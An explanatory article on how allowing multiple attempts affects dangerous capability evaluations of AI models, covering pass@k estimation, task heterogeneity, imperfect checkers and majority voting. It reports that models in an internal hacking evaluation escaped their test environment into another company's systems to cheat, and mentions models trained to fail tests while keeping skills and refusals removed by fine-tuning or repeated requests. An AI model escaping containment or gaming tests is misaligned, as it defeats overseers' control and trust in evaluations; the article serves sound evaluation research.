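# Permitting multiple attempts when testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

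## What a dangerous capability test measures, and what the number of attempts changes

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a person make a pathogen. These tests usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sophisticated cyberattacks, and AI research that a model carries out on its own, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. Some developers also test whether a model could deceive the people in charge of it and undermine their control.

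Some of these tests are question sets that a program grades. Others give the model a task to carry out. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common test of hacking ability, an evaluator hides a string of characters (the flag) on a vulnerable machine, and the model passes if it returns the string. The most expensive tests are trials in which some novice volunteers work through a simulated task with the model's help and others use only ordinary online resources. The number of attempts matters most when the model works alone. An attempt is one independent run on a task from a fresh start. The checker is whatever distinguishes a successful attempt from a failed one, such as the hidden flag, a test program, or an expert who reads the output.

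AI companies test their own models, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic publish reports of the results. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as METR, a research nonprofit, also run tests. Methods are slowly converging. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, has published a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

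### From a score to a decision

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats a skill as dangerous when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm, so an impressive skill is not dangerous in itself. Whether a skill weakens such a constraint depends on who has the model. A program that exploits a known software flaw adds little to what a state intelligence agency can already do, but may add a great deal to what a beginner can do.

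Evaluators therefore start from a threat model, which is a description of who would use a model to cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. (The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, uses "risk modelling" instead because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.) A developer uses its threat models to set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model being able to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. If tests indicate that a model has reached a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards or reassess the remaining risk before going ahead.

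Someone still has to judge whether a test score means the model has crossed the threshold. In an example protocol of March 2024, METR split that work into separate judgements: how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, how likely a model with a given score is to cause one, and how far to adjust the score for what the model could do after more training or more skilful prompting. METR was willing to name only one cut-off, which it called very conservative. It scored a model by roughly the length of task, in human working hours, at which the model's failures on easier tasks balance its successes on harder ones. If a model scored below one hour, METR thought it unlikely that the risk of catastrophe was above 0.1%, even if the developer then scaled the model up fourfold. The one-hour figure is now out of date. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber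 tasks models can complete alone has been doubling every few months. The procedure still fairly describes what a careful developer would do.

Developers often do less. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices on his website AI Lab Watch, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that models often score well on the tests, and that the companies usually do not explain why these results indicate safety. For instance, OpenAI ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges. But one of its systems had scored 70% on them, and OpenAI did not state what score would have changed its conclusion. A bare percentage is also hard to interpret because it depends on how many attempts the model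 had.

### Why the answer is a probability

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it normally draws each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. Two attempts at the same task can therefore diverge at an early word, and on a long task the difference grows. The model might inspect the right file in the first minute of one attempt, but in another use up its whole token budget (the limit on how much text it may read and write) on an approach that fails.

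Evaluators can reduce the randomness in a model's outputs by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the model should always choose the most likely token, but the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs still vary, for example because of how a provider's computers process many users' requests in batches. METR found that success varied widely across repeated runs with identical prompts at temperature zero. It also advised against using that setting because it seemed to make models perform worse.

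Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), addressed to the American standards agency, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with five runs on each task. The same system frequently succeeded on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. The answer to "can the model do this?" is therefore a probability, and the evaluator has to decide which one to report.

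Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 1 attempt out of 10. An evaluator who allows one attempt will report a success rate of 10%. Another evaluator tests the same model on the same task, but allows ten attempts and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That evaluator will correctly report about 65%, since the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%.

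Four terms cover most of what evaluators do with repeated attempts:

- pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks in the test. In the example it is 10%.
- pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, again averaged over tasks. In the example pass@10 is about 65%.
- Best-of-n means making n attempts and keeping the one that a scorer rates highest. The scorer may be a program, a model or a person, and only the attempt it picks counts.
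- Self-consistency means making many attempts and submitting the most common final answer. Other names for it are majority vote and consensus.

These metrics measure different things, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out, and evaluators should choose among them based on what they want to know. A high pass@k shows that the model's range of outputs includes a correct solution. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, uses the measure this way and credits it to Chen and colleagues (2021). Self-consistency is much more demanding, because an answer that appears once in ten attempts will seldom win a vote.

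Averaging over tasks can also mislead. The Princeton researchers distinguish a system that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails on different tasks each time. Both might have a pass@1 of 10%, but if the first always solves the same tenth of the tasks and never the others, further attempts don't raise its score.

Companies do not use a standard number of attempts. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight companies reported for their 2025 models. Anthropic gave pass@5 results for a virology test, OpenAI used pass@12 for hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the institute found no mention of repeated attempts or of any other work to bring out the models' full ability. The model in the example, which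 has a constant 1 in 10 chance of success on each attempt, would score 41% with five attempts, 72% with twelve and more than 99% with fifty. Without a correction for the number of attempts, comparisons between companies' scores reflect differences in scoring rules as much as differences between models.

The effect also occurs in real tests. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability. According to Stein-Perlman, the company later recalculated the score to give the model several attempts, and it rose to about 0.72.

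METR considered the objection that a model which can do a dangerous task 10% of the time is surely risky already, but still chose to average over runs, which gives the lower number. Part of its reasoning was that a threshold of the form "the model does this at least once" gives unstable results. In the example, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will find the model capable about two times in three and incapable the other time, even though the model is the same. METR worried that evaluators could rerun a test until it gave the result they wanted, and that people would trust the test less if a second evaluation put the same model in a lower class.

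### What the tests try to bring out

The number of attempts is one of several things evaluators can change to see more of what a model can do. This work is called elicitation, and it also includes better prompts, tools such as a web browser or a command line, software that helps the model manage a long task, and fine-tuning, which is a modest amount of extra training. Poor elicitation can make a test nearly worthless as reassurance. Stein-Perlman notes that other researchers raised performance on one set of cybersecurity tests that Meta had run from 5% to 100% with better elicitation. He did not think the model was dangerous, but Meta's grounds for ruling out the danger were unsound.

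How much elicitation is enough depends on what the score is meant to represent. METR's March 2024 guidelines aimed for a score that reflects the capabilities people could reach with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", rather than the model exactly as it is on the day of the test. Such enhancement includes prompting and tools as well as further training. Someone who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has released openly, can fine-tune it. Even if nobody outside the company can do that, a great many users will try different approaches on a widely used model, and an evaluator can hardly put an upper bound on what clever prompting will achieve. METR also considered that active elicitation makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping the underlying skill.

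The evaluator does not have to make every possible improvement to get such a score. METR proposed doing some basic elicitation and then examining the remaining failures. If a failure has an easy, general fix (for example, the model submits an answer without checking it, or a bug cuts off the instructions), the evaluator fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts the attempt as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a hard technical point, and a serious effort on practice tasks has not fixed the problem, the attempt still counts as a failure. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as informed guesses.

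A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and a small amount of fine-tuning will probably remove the refusal. According to the Frontier Model Forum, even attackers with few resources can get past a model's safety training with prompt tricks or basic fine-tuning, so a test on the standard version would miss abilities that are within their reach. Evaluators therefore usually test versions that rarely or never refuse, commonly called "helpful-only" or "low-refusal" models. Propensity evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, including whether it would do something harmful unasked. A single incident can involve both ability and propensity. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them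 cheat. CSIS treats the episode as a case of both dangerous ability and unintended behaviour.

Repeated requests can also overcome the refusals of a model that still has its safeguards, but whether a model refuses is a separate question from what it is able to do.

### Three reasons to allow many attempts

In 2024 Stein-Perlman drew up a list of good practice for companies that test for dangerous capabilities, most of it already familiar to people in the field. One item on it concerns attempts. Where the threat model makes it relevant, as he thought it often does in coding, a company should permit many attempts and score with pass@k. In other cases it should either permit many attempts all the same or use a weaker technique, such as best-of-n or self-consistency. He gave his reasons in a couple of sentences: many attempts can match the threat model, they can provide a safety buffer, and they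 can indicate what models will be able to do in the near future, including after more post-training. (Post-training is the training that follows a model's initial training on text. It includes reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.)

These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence. They are easy to confuse because they all support the same practice.

Whether many attempts match the threat model depends on the situation of the person misusing the model. An attacker who can run the hacking task ten times, at little cost and without being noticed, and can tell when an attempt has worked, has a 65% chance of success, but the chance is only 10% if the first failure raises the alarm. METR's other reason for averaging also came from its threat model. Its tasks were mostly routine steps, and an autonomous system would have to chain dozens of them together. A system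 that succeeds at each step one time in ten would complete three in a row only once in a thousand tries. METR expected to want a different rule for a task like building a bioweapon, where one success among many parallel attempts could be enough.

The argument from a safety buffer can hold even if the attacker gets only one try. A safety buffer is the margin between the result that triggers a response and the level of ability that would be dangerous. Suppose the evaluator's prompts and tools are mediocre, and a more skilful team could raise the model's success on a single attempt from 10% to 50%. A company that acts on the pass@10 figure of 65% then has some margin, but it would have none if the skilful team could reach 90%. Justifying the buffer therefore requires evidence of how much a more skilful team could improve the model's success, rather than evidence of attackers' habits.

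The last reason is a prediction about training. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 10 tries. Stein-Perlman quotes its explanation, which was that it expected developers could easily raise a 10% success rate to a much higher one. That may well be right, but testing it would require taking the tasks that a model solves only occasionally and measuring how often its successors solve them on the first attempt.

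## How the chance of success grows with more attempts

All three reasons for allowing many attempts depend on how fast a model's chance of success rises with more attempts. This can be calculated for a single task with a line of algebra, but across a whole test it also depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty, which can't be determined from a single score.

### One task

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a task succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for the next, the probability that k attempts all fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself k times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so for this task

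pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An extra attempt helps only when all the earlier ones have failed, so each attempt adds less than the one before. When p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is 10%, the first attempt adds 10 percentage points, the second adds 9 and the tenth adds about 4. Reaching a 95% chance of at least one success takes 29 attempts. For small p, it takes roughly 3 divided by p, or about 300 attempts when p is 1% and 3,000 when it is 0.1%.

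Tasks within a single test can differ this much in their chance of success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems. They print three of the problems, on which a single attempt succeeded with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten attempts would almost certainly solve the first, and would solve the second 84% of the time and the third 5% of the time. A hundred attempts would raise the third to 39%. Over all 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt, and a version trained further on correct programs solved 77.5% within a hundred attempts.

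The formula does not account for how varied a model's outputs are. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that two models with the same p have the same pass@k for every k, even if one keeps repeating the same mistake and the other makes a new one each time. They trained a small model on school mathematics using two methods, one that increased the variety of its answers and one that reduced it, and found that neither consistently scored higher on pass@8 or pass@32.

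Variety can still matter indirectly, because the settings that increase it also change p. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100. A plausible reason is that extra randomness makes the model fail more often on tasks it usually solves, but gives it a chance on tasks it would otherwise get wrong in the same way every time. An evaluator who tunes the settings for a single attempt and then reports pass@k will therefore probably understate what the model could achieve with many attempts.

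### Estimating pass@k

In practice nobody knows p. An evaluator could make k attempts at each task and record whether any succeeded, but this yields only a yes or no per task, and the resulting score is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts, with n at least as large as k, and counted the c successes. They then calculated the chance that k attempts picked at random from those n would include at least one success:

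estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The test's score is the average of this estimate over all tasks. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100.

Suppose an evaluator makes 16 attempts and reports pass@12, as OpenAI does in its hacking tests, and 2 of the 16 succeed. There are 1,820 ways to choose 12 attempts from the 16, and 91 of them, or 5%, contain only failures. The estimated chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds is therefore 95%.

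Putting the observed success rate, 2 in 16 or 12.5%, into the formula for one task gives about 80%, but this shortcut underestimates the chance of success on average. The chance that every attempt fails does not change in a straight line with p, so an observed rate that is too low raises the calculated chance of total failure by more than a rate that is too high by the same amount lowers it. If an evaluator makes ten attempts at a task with a true p of 10%, the shortcut gives an average pass@10 of 49%, when the right answer is 65%. Chen and colleagues prove that their estimator is correct on average. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the shortcut's error is unsafe because it makes the model look less capable than it is.

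An estimator can be right on average and still be far off on a single task. For example, a task with p at 10% has a true pass@12 of 72%. If the model makes 16 attempts, there is about a 19% chance that none succeeds, which gives an estimate of 0, and about a 33% chance that exactly one succeeds, which gives 75%. In the remaining cases the estimate is 95% or more. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes most of this noise, but much of it remains in a test with only a handful. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on an alternative design of language model, works out the worst-case error for several benchmarks and recommends making at least two to four times as many attempts as the k in the reported score. For pass@12, that means at least 24 to 48 attempts, rather than the 16 in this example.

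### Tests with the same average

The formula for one task does not apply to a test's average. Each of the four imaginary tests below has a pass@1 of 10%.

| Test | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| Half the tasks have p = 20%, the rest 0 | 10% | 45% | 50% |
| A fifth of the tasks have p = 46%, the rest 1% | 10% | 28% | 71% |
| A tenth of the tasks always succeed, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

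In the first test, a user who keeps trying can eventually complete every task, while in the last, more attempts don't raise the chance of success. Of the two middle tests, the one with the higher success rate at ten attempts has the lower rate at a hundred, so which of two models scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts.

For a given average success rate, further attempts help most when all the tasks are equally hard. Putting a whole test's average success rate into the formula therefore overstates pass@k when the tasks differ in difficulty. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on searching for security flaws with limited resources, notes that this happens even when the attempts at each task are independent. The shortcut above understates pass@k, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

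For the same reason, nobody can use the published averages alone to convert one company's pass@5 score to pass@12 for comparison with another company's. The conversion requires the number of successes on each task.

### Experiments with thousands of attempts

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurements of how scores grow with more attempts, in *Large Language Monkeys*. They used five sets of tasks: two of mathematical word problems, one of formal proofs, one of programming-contest problems, and SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from open-source projects. On the first four sets, two Llama 3 models from Meta made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. Each attempt on SWE-bench Lite is a long exchange in which the model searches and edits a codebase, so they limited the model used there, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, to 250 attempts per fault.

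DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system of the time fixed 43% with a single attempt. Smaller models gained even more in relative terms. Over 10,000 attempts, Google's Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming-contest problems, and Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on the harder set of word problems. The last figure may be too high, because the checker compared only final answers and so counted lucky guesses as solutions. No Pythia model solved any of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspected that those models had seen too little code in training.

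These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the shape of the curves has held up better. Over several orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in attempts often added roughly the same number of percentage points. Brown and colleagues fitted the curves with an equation in which the logarithm of the score follows a power of k. The equation fitted most models and tasks well but some poorly, most obviously the formal proofs. They also noticed that models from the same family produced curves of similar shape, shifted sideways on the logarithmic scale of attempts. This means that a weaker model needed a roughly fixed multiple of the stronger model's attempts to match its score.

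This regularity is odd because the formula for one task has the chance of failure falling exponentially, with each additional attempt removing the same share of the remaining chance of failure. Under a power law, removing a fixed share takes a doubling of attempts, so failure falls far more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) sought to explain the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the Pythia results on 128 mathematics problems and another team's data from repeated attempts to get leading models to comply with 159 harmful requests. They found that the chance of failure fell exponentially for each individual problem or request, and that only the averages across them followed a power law.

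Their explanation is that a few tasks have a very small p. If a test's tasks have values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts and 1% after ninety-nine. A single task with p at 50%, the average for this test, would have a failure rate of only 0.2% after nine attempts. The average falls slowly because the model usually solves the easier tasks in the first few attempts, and most of the remaining failures come from tasks that it hardly ever solves.

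Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that the average failure rate after k attempts falls in proportion to k^(−b) for large k if and only if the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is a task's chance of success on a single attempt. A smaller b means more tasks that are nearly impossible. The result also explains why one model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception and complied with repeated harmful requests faster than any power law would predict. Every request had succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

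The exponent b largely determines how many more attempts are needed to reduce the failure rate further. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calculates that each halving of the failure rate takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when b is 1 and 16 times as many when b is 0.25. If the model has no chance of solving some tasks, the success rate levels off below 100% however many attempts are allowed.

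Evaluators can seldom tell a p of zero from a very small one. Brown and colleagues observe that any model that gives every possible output some probability, however small, would eventually solve every problem. Pythia's 10,000 failures on a contest problem are compatible with a p of up to 0.03%. In practice, evaluators need to know whether p is large enough to matter within the number of attempts someone could really make.

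### Predicting large k from a few attempts

Running ten thousand attempts at a task that takes hours would be very expensive, and an attacker may be able to afford more attempts than the evaluator. Several researchers have therefore tried to predict pass@k for large k from a modest number of attempts.

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated how p varies across the tasks and calculated the curve of score against k from that. The obvious alternative is to plot the score against k on logarithmic axes and extend the line. Tasks on which no attempt had succeeded were hard to handle, because p could be anywhere from zero to somewhat above one divided by the number of attempts. The researchers counted these tasks and chose a distribution of p that put the same share of tasks in that range. On artificial data with a known exponent, the relative error in their estimate of the exponent was about a tenth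 of the error from extending the line.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a harder test, because it checks predictions against real results. It used 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Extending the line did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method based on fitting a distribution did better, but consistently underestimated pass@k when k was large. The paper's own method, which also adapts how it divides the attempts among problems, was the most accurate. For safety, the underestimates are more worrying than the impossible predictions, because they are harder to notice.

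All of these methods require an assumption about the hardest tasks. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) explains why. With n attempts per task, the results determine only the average across tasks of p, of p squared, and so on up to the nth power. Calculating pass@k requires these averages up to the kth power. When k is larger than n, some are missing, and adding more tasks does not supply them.

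An evaluator who makes one attempt per task learns only the average success rate. If that is 10%, pass@10 could be anywhere from 10% to 65%, the figures for the last and first tests in the table. A second attempt per task narrows the range considerably. In the table's second test, where half the tasks have a p of 20%, pass@2 is 18% and pass@10 is 45%. A test in which the model always succeeds on 1.2% of the tasks and has a p of 8.9% on the rest has the same pass@1 and pass@2, but its pass@10 is 61%. These two tests are the extreme cases, so an evaluator with these results from two attempts per task could only place pass@10 between 45% and 61%.

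I think a score for k attempts requires at least k attempts per task. A score for more attempts than evaluators ran is a forecast, and they should state its assumptions.

### What a few attempts can rule out

Small samples also leave p uncertain. If a model fails all ten of its attempts, the one-sided 95% upper limit on p is 26%, because a model with that p would fail ten times in a row 5% of the time. A hundred straight failures lower the limit to about 3%. Three successes in ten attempts give a two-sided 95% interval from roughly 7% to 65%, which covers both a model that seldom manages the task and one that usually does.

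A run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a second run of the same length would also fail. If the success rate per attempt were at the upper limit of 26%, ten new attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who wants to rule out success within a hundred attempts needs far more than a hundred failures.

Pooling the tasks does not solve the problem, because a low average p can hide a high p on one task. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of twenty tasks, the 200 failures put the average p below about 1.5%. But one of those tasks could still have a p of 20%, since such a task produces ten straight failures about 11% of the time. If that task is the one that matters in the threat model, the average is a poor guide to the risk.

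Comparing two systems reliably can take many attempts. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had AI agents try to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times under fixed settings. Results typically varied more between identical runs of one combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They also cite work by Bjarnason and colleagues on a benchmark of 500 software tasks, where detecting a two-point improvement in pass@1 took about 9 full runs and detecting a one-point improvement took about 36.

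### When attempts are not independent

All these calculations treat attempts at a given task as independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, makes the same assumption to estimate how often models give unsafe answers, but calls it a practical approximation. Shared conditions, such as temporary faults in the provider's service or rate limits, can make attempts succeed or fail together. The calculated interval then understates the true uncertainty.

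Shared conditions can also reduce the benefit of trying again. Suppose the state of a provider's service gives the model a p of 50% on one day in five and 0% on the other four. The average p is 10%, but ten attempts on a single day succeed at least once only about 20% of the time. Spreading them over ten unrelated days brings the chance back to 65%. This example is extreme, but Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that the software build, load and routing behind a hosted model can change at any time without the user's knowledge.

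The test environment can also make attempts depend on each other. If one attempt leaves a file or an open connection on the target machine, the model faces a different task on its next attempt. Such leftovers can help the model, and so can notes from an earlier failure, although a model that works from its own notes is really making one longer attempt.

### Succeeding every time

The probability that all k attempts succeed is usually written pass^k, and for one task with independent attempts it equals p^k. Pass^k can only fall as k increases, while pass@k can only rise. If p is 50%, a model has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 12.5% chance of succeeding in all three.

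Recent models still show a wide gap between the two. *CUA-SWE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could repair software while operating it through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. In one part of the test, three models made three attempts at each of 29 faults in games.

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Solved at least once in three | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
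| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 29 | 18 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 of 29 | 9 of 29 | 1 of 29 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5 of 29 | 12 of 29 | 4 of 29 |

GPT-6 Astra scored 62% by one measure and 34% by the other. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31% and 3%, so it succeeded only unreliably at most of the tasks it could do.

The results also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 50.6% of its attempts overall. If every task had been equally hard, it should have solved about 88% of them at least once in three attempts and about 13% all three times. The real figures are much closer together because many tasks were either easy for it or very hard. Even so, three failures on a task are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt, so they don't show that the 11 tasks it never solved are beyond it.

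All three models did worse on their first attempt at the games than on their second and third. Of the eight tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved on some attempts but not others, it solved only one on the first attempt. If the order of the attempts made no difference, a split this uneven against the first attempt would occur less than 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues started every attempt from a fresh workspace, but something may still have differed between the first round and the later ones. The pattern did not recur on the benchmark's web-development tasks, where GPT-6 Astra's first attempts were about as good as its average and GPT-5.6 Sol's were better than its average.

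## How one answer is picked from many attempts

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds, even if nobody could have identified the successful one. It therefore assumes a perfect checker, which accepts every success and rejects every failure. But anyone who wants to use a model's work has to choose one attempt, and most ways of choosing make mistakes.

These mistakes can hide the model's success on more than half of the problems it solved. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalysed data from an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which Llama 3 8B attempted each of 128 mathematics problems 10,000 times. On average, 27% of attempts were right. At least one attempt was right for 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was right for only about 43%, and further attempts did not raise that share.

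The chance of submitting a right answer is the chance that at least one attempt is right, multiplied by the chance of picking a right one if so. More attempts always raise the first chance, but their effect on the second depends on the method of picking.

### Successes that need no judgement

In a capture-the-flag exercise, nobody can guess a long random flag, so a model that returns it must have found it. A working exploit is almost as easy to confirm, because the evaluator can run it and see whether it takes control of the target. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of software that checks mathematical proofs and never accepts a false one, but they note that most fields have no such checker.

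With a checker like this, the model can keep trying until one attempt passes, and its chance of success within k attempts is pass@k. If the checker misses some successes, extra attempts can make up for it. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the checker accepts only half of those successes. Ten attempts then produce an accepted answer 40% of the time, compared with 65% if the checker missed none, but twenty attempts raise the rate to 64%. Extra attempts cannot correct the opposite error, where the checker accepts failures.

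### Test programs that accept wrong answers

Software tasks usually come with a test program, which runs the model's code on a few inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. Code can pass and still be wrong. For example, one problem in HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' programming test, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues found a solution that also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

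Suppose that 1% of attempts at a task truly succeed, and another 2% fail but pass the tests. A user makes k attempts and submits one that passed. Iyengar gives the chance that it is right as

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

where a is the share of attempts that are right and pass the tests, and s is the share that pass at all. Here a is 1% and s is 3%.

| Attempts | At least one is right (pass@k) | At least one passes the tests | The submitted one is right |
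|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% | 32% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 33% |

With ten attempts, the user does nearly as well as with a perfect checker. With a hundred, at least one almost always passes, but only a third of those that pass are right, and more attempts will not change that fraction.

An evaluator who trusts the same tests makes a different mistake, reporting the third column as the model's pass@k and so overstating it. The error is worst on tasks the model cannot do. If 2% of its failures pass the tests, a hundred attempts will produce at least one apparent success 87% of the time. A checker that is good enough for one attempt can therefore be useless for a hundred. Pass@k is informative only if the checker accepts failures at a rate well below 1/k.

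Stroebl and colleagues measured the problem on HumanEval and a second set of simple programming tasks. They used the original tests to pick programs and a much larger set of hidden tests to judge whether those programs were correct. The weaker a model was, the more often its passing programs were faulty. For many of the weaker models, the share of passing programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o.

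They also worked out how many attempts are worth making if a faulty program does damage. A working program earned one point, and a faulty one that passed the tests lost points. When a faulty program lost four times as many points as a working one earned, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though computing was free. This is because a model solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, and a program that passes the tests on the remaining hard problems is more likely to be faulty. The exact numbers are a weak guide to other settings because the programs were short, the models dated from 2024 or earlier, and some models did best with many more attempts when the penalty was small.

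Later work supports the main finding but complicates it. Iyengar found that the share of a model's wrong programs that pass the tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for the early Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with what Stroebl and colleagues found, because a strong model also produces fewer wrong programs. If a model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 3% of its passing programs are faulty, whereas if a model is right 10% of the time and 5% of its errors pass, 31% of its passing programs are faulty.

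When an evaluator reuses a test program on a newer model, the tests will miss a larger share of mistakes than they did with the old model. On a task the new model still can't do, each missed mistake counts as a false success. Someone therefore has to check a sample of the accepted attempts by hand for each new model.

### Models that score answers

When nobody can write a program to test the answers, an evaluator can have another model score them and use best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n attempts.

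As the number of attempts grows, the selected answer comes from higher in the range of scores. The result therefore depends less on how well the scorer separates good answers from bad ones on average, and more on how many of the very highest-scoring answers are right. If some kind of wrong answer gets the top score, more attempts make it more likely that such an answer appears and is selected.

Iyengar's results show how much the accuracy of a selection method varies between subjects. A scorer that combined the verdicts of many models rated answers from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the highest-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time with 4 to 64 attempts. Submitting an answer accepted by a judge, a language model that accepts or rejects each answer, was right about 81% of the time. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same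 scorer was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to a judge.

Asking more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Using a majority vote over nine judge calls, instead of a single call, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, and the final success rate hardly changed. On the science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when there were 64 attempts to choose from.

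A strict judge can also lower the success rate when there are few attempts. Iyengar used data from an agent that repaired faults in real software and a model that judged each repair. When the agent had only one attempt, submitting it unchecked fixed 32.5% of the faults. Requiring the judge's approval lowered that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some good repairs and the agent had no other attempt to submit.

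### Majority vote

Self-consistency needs no checker or scorer at all. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for questions that a model answers by reasoning step by step. The procedure is:

1. Give the model the question, with a few worked examples that show their reasoning.
2. Draw many answers at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning differs from one to the next. Wang and colleagues used 40.
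3. Discard the reasoning, count the final answers and submit the most common one.

Voting relies on the idea that sound lines of reasoning all reach the same answer, while mistaken ones reach different answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Smaller models gained less, and UL2, with 20 billion parameters, rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model assigned to its answer. This made almost no difference, because the model gave right and wrong answers similar probabilities.

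Voting requires answers that a program can match, such as numbers or letters. Two working exploits may share hardly a line, so there are no matching answers to count. Wang and colleagues suggest that voting could work for free text if there were a good measure of whether two answers agree.

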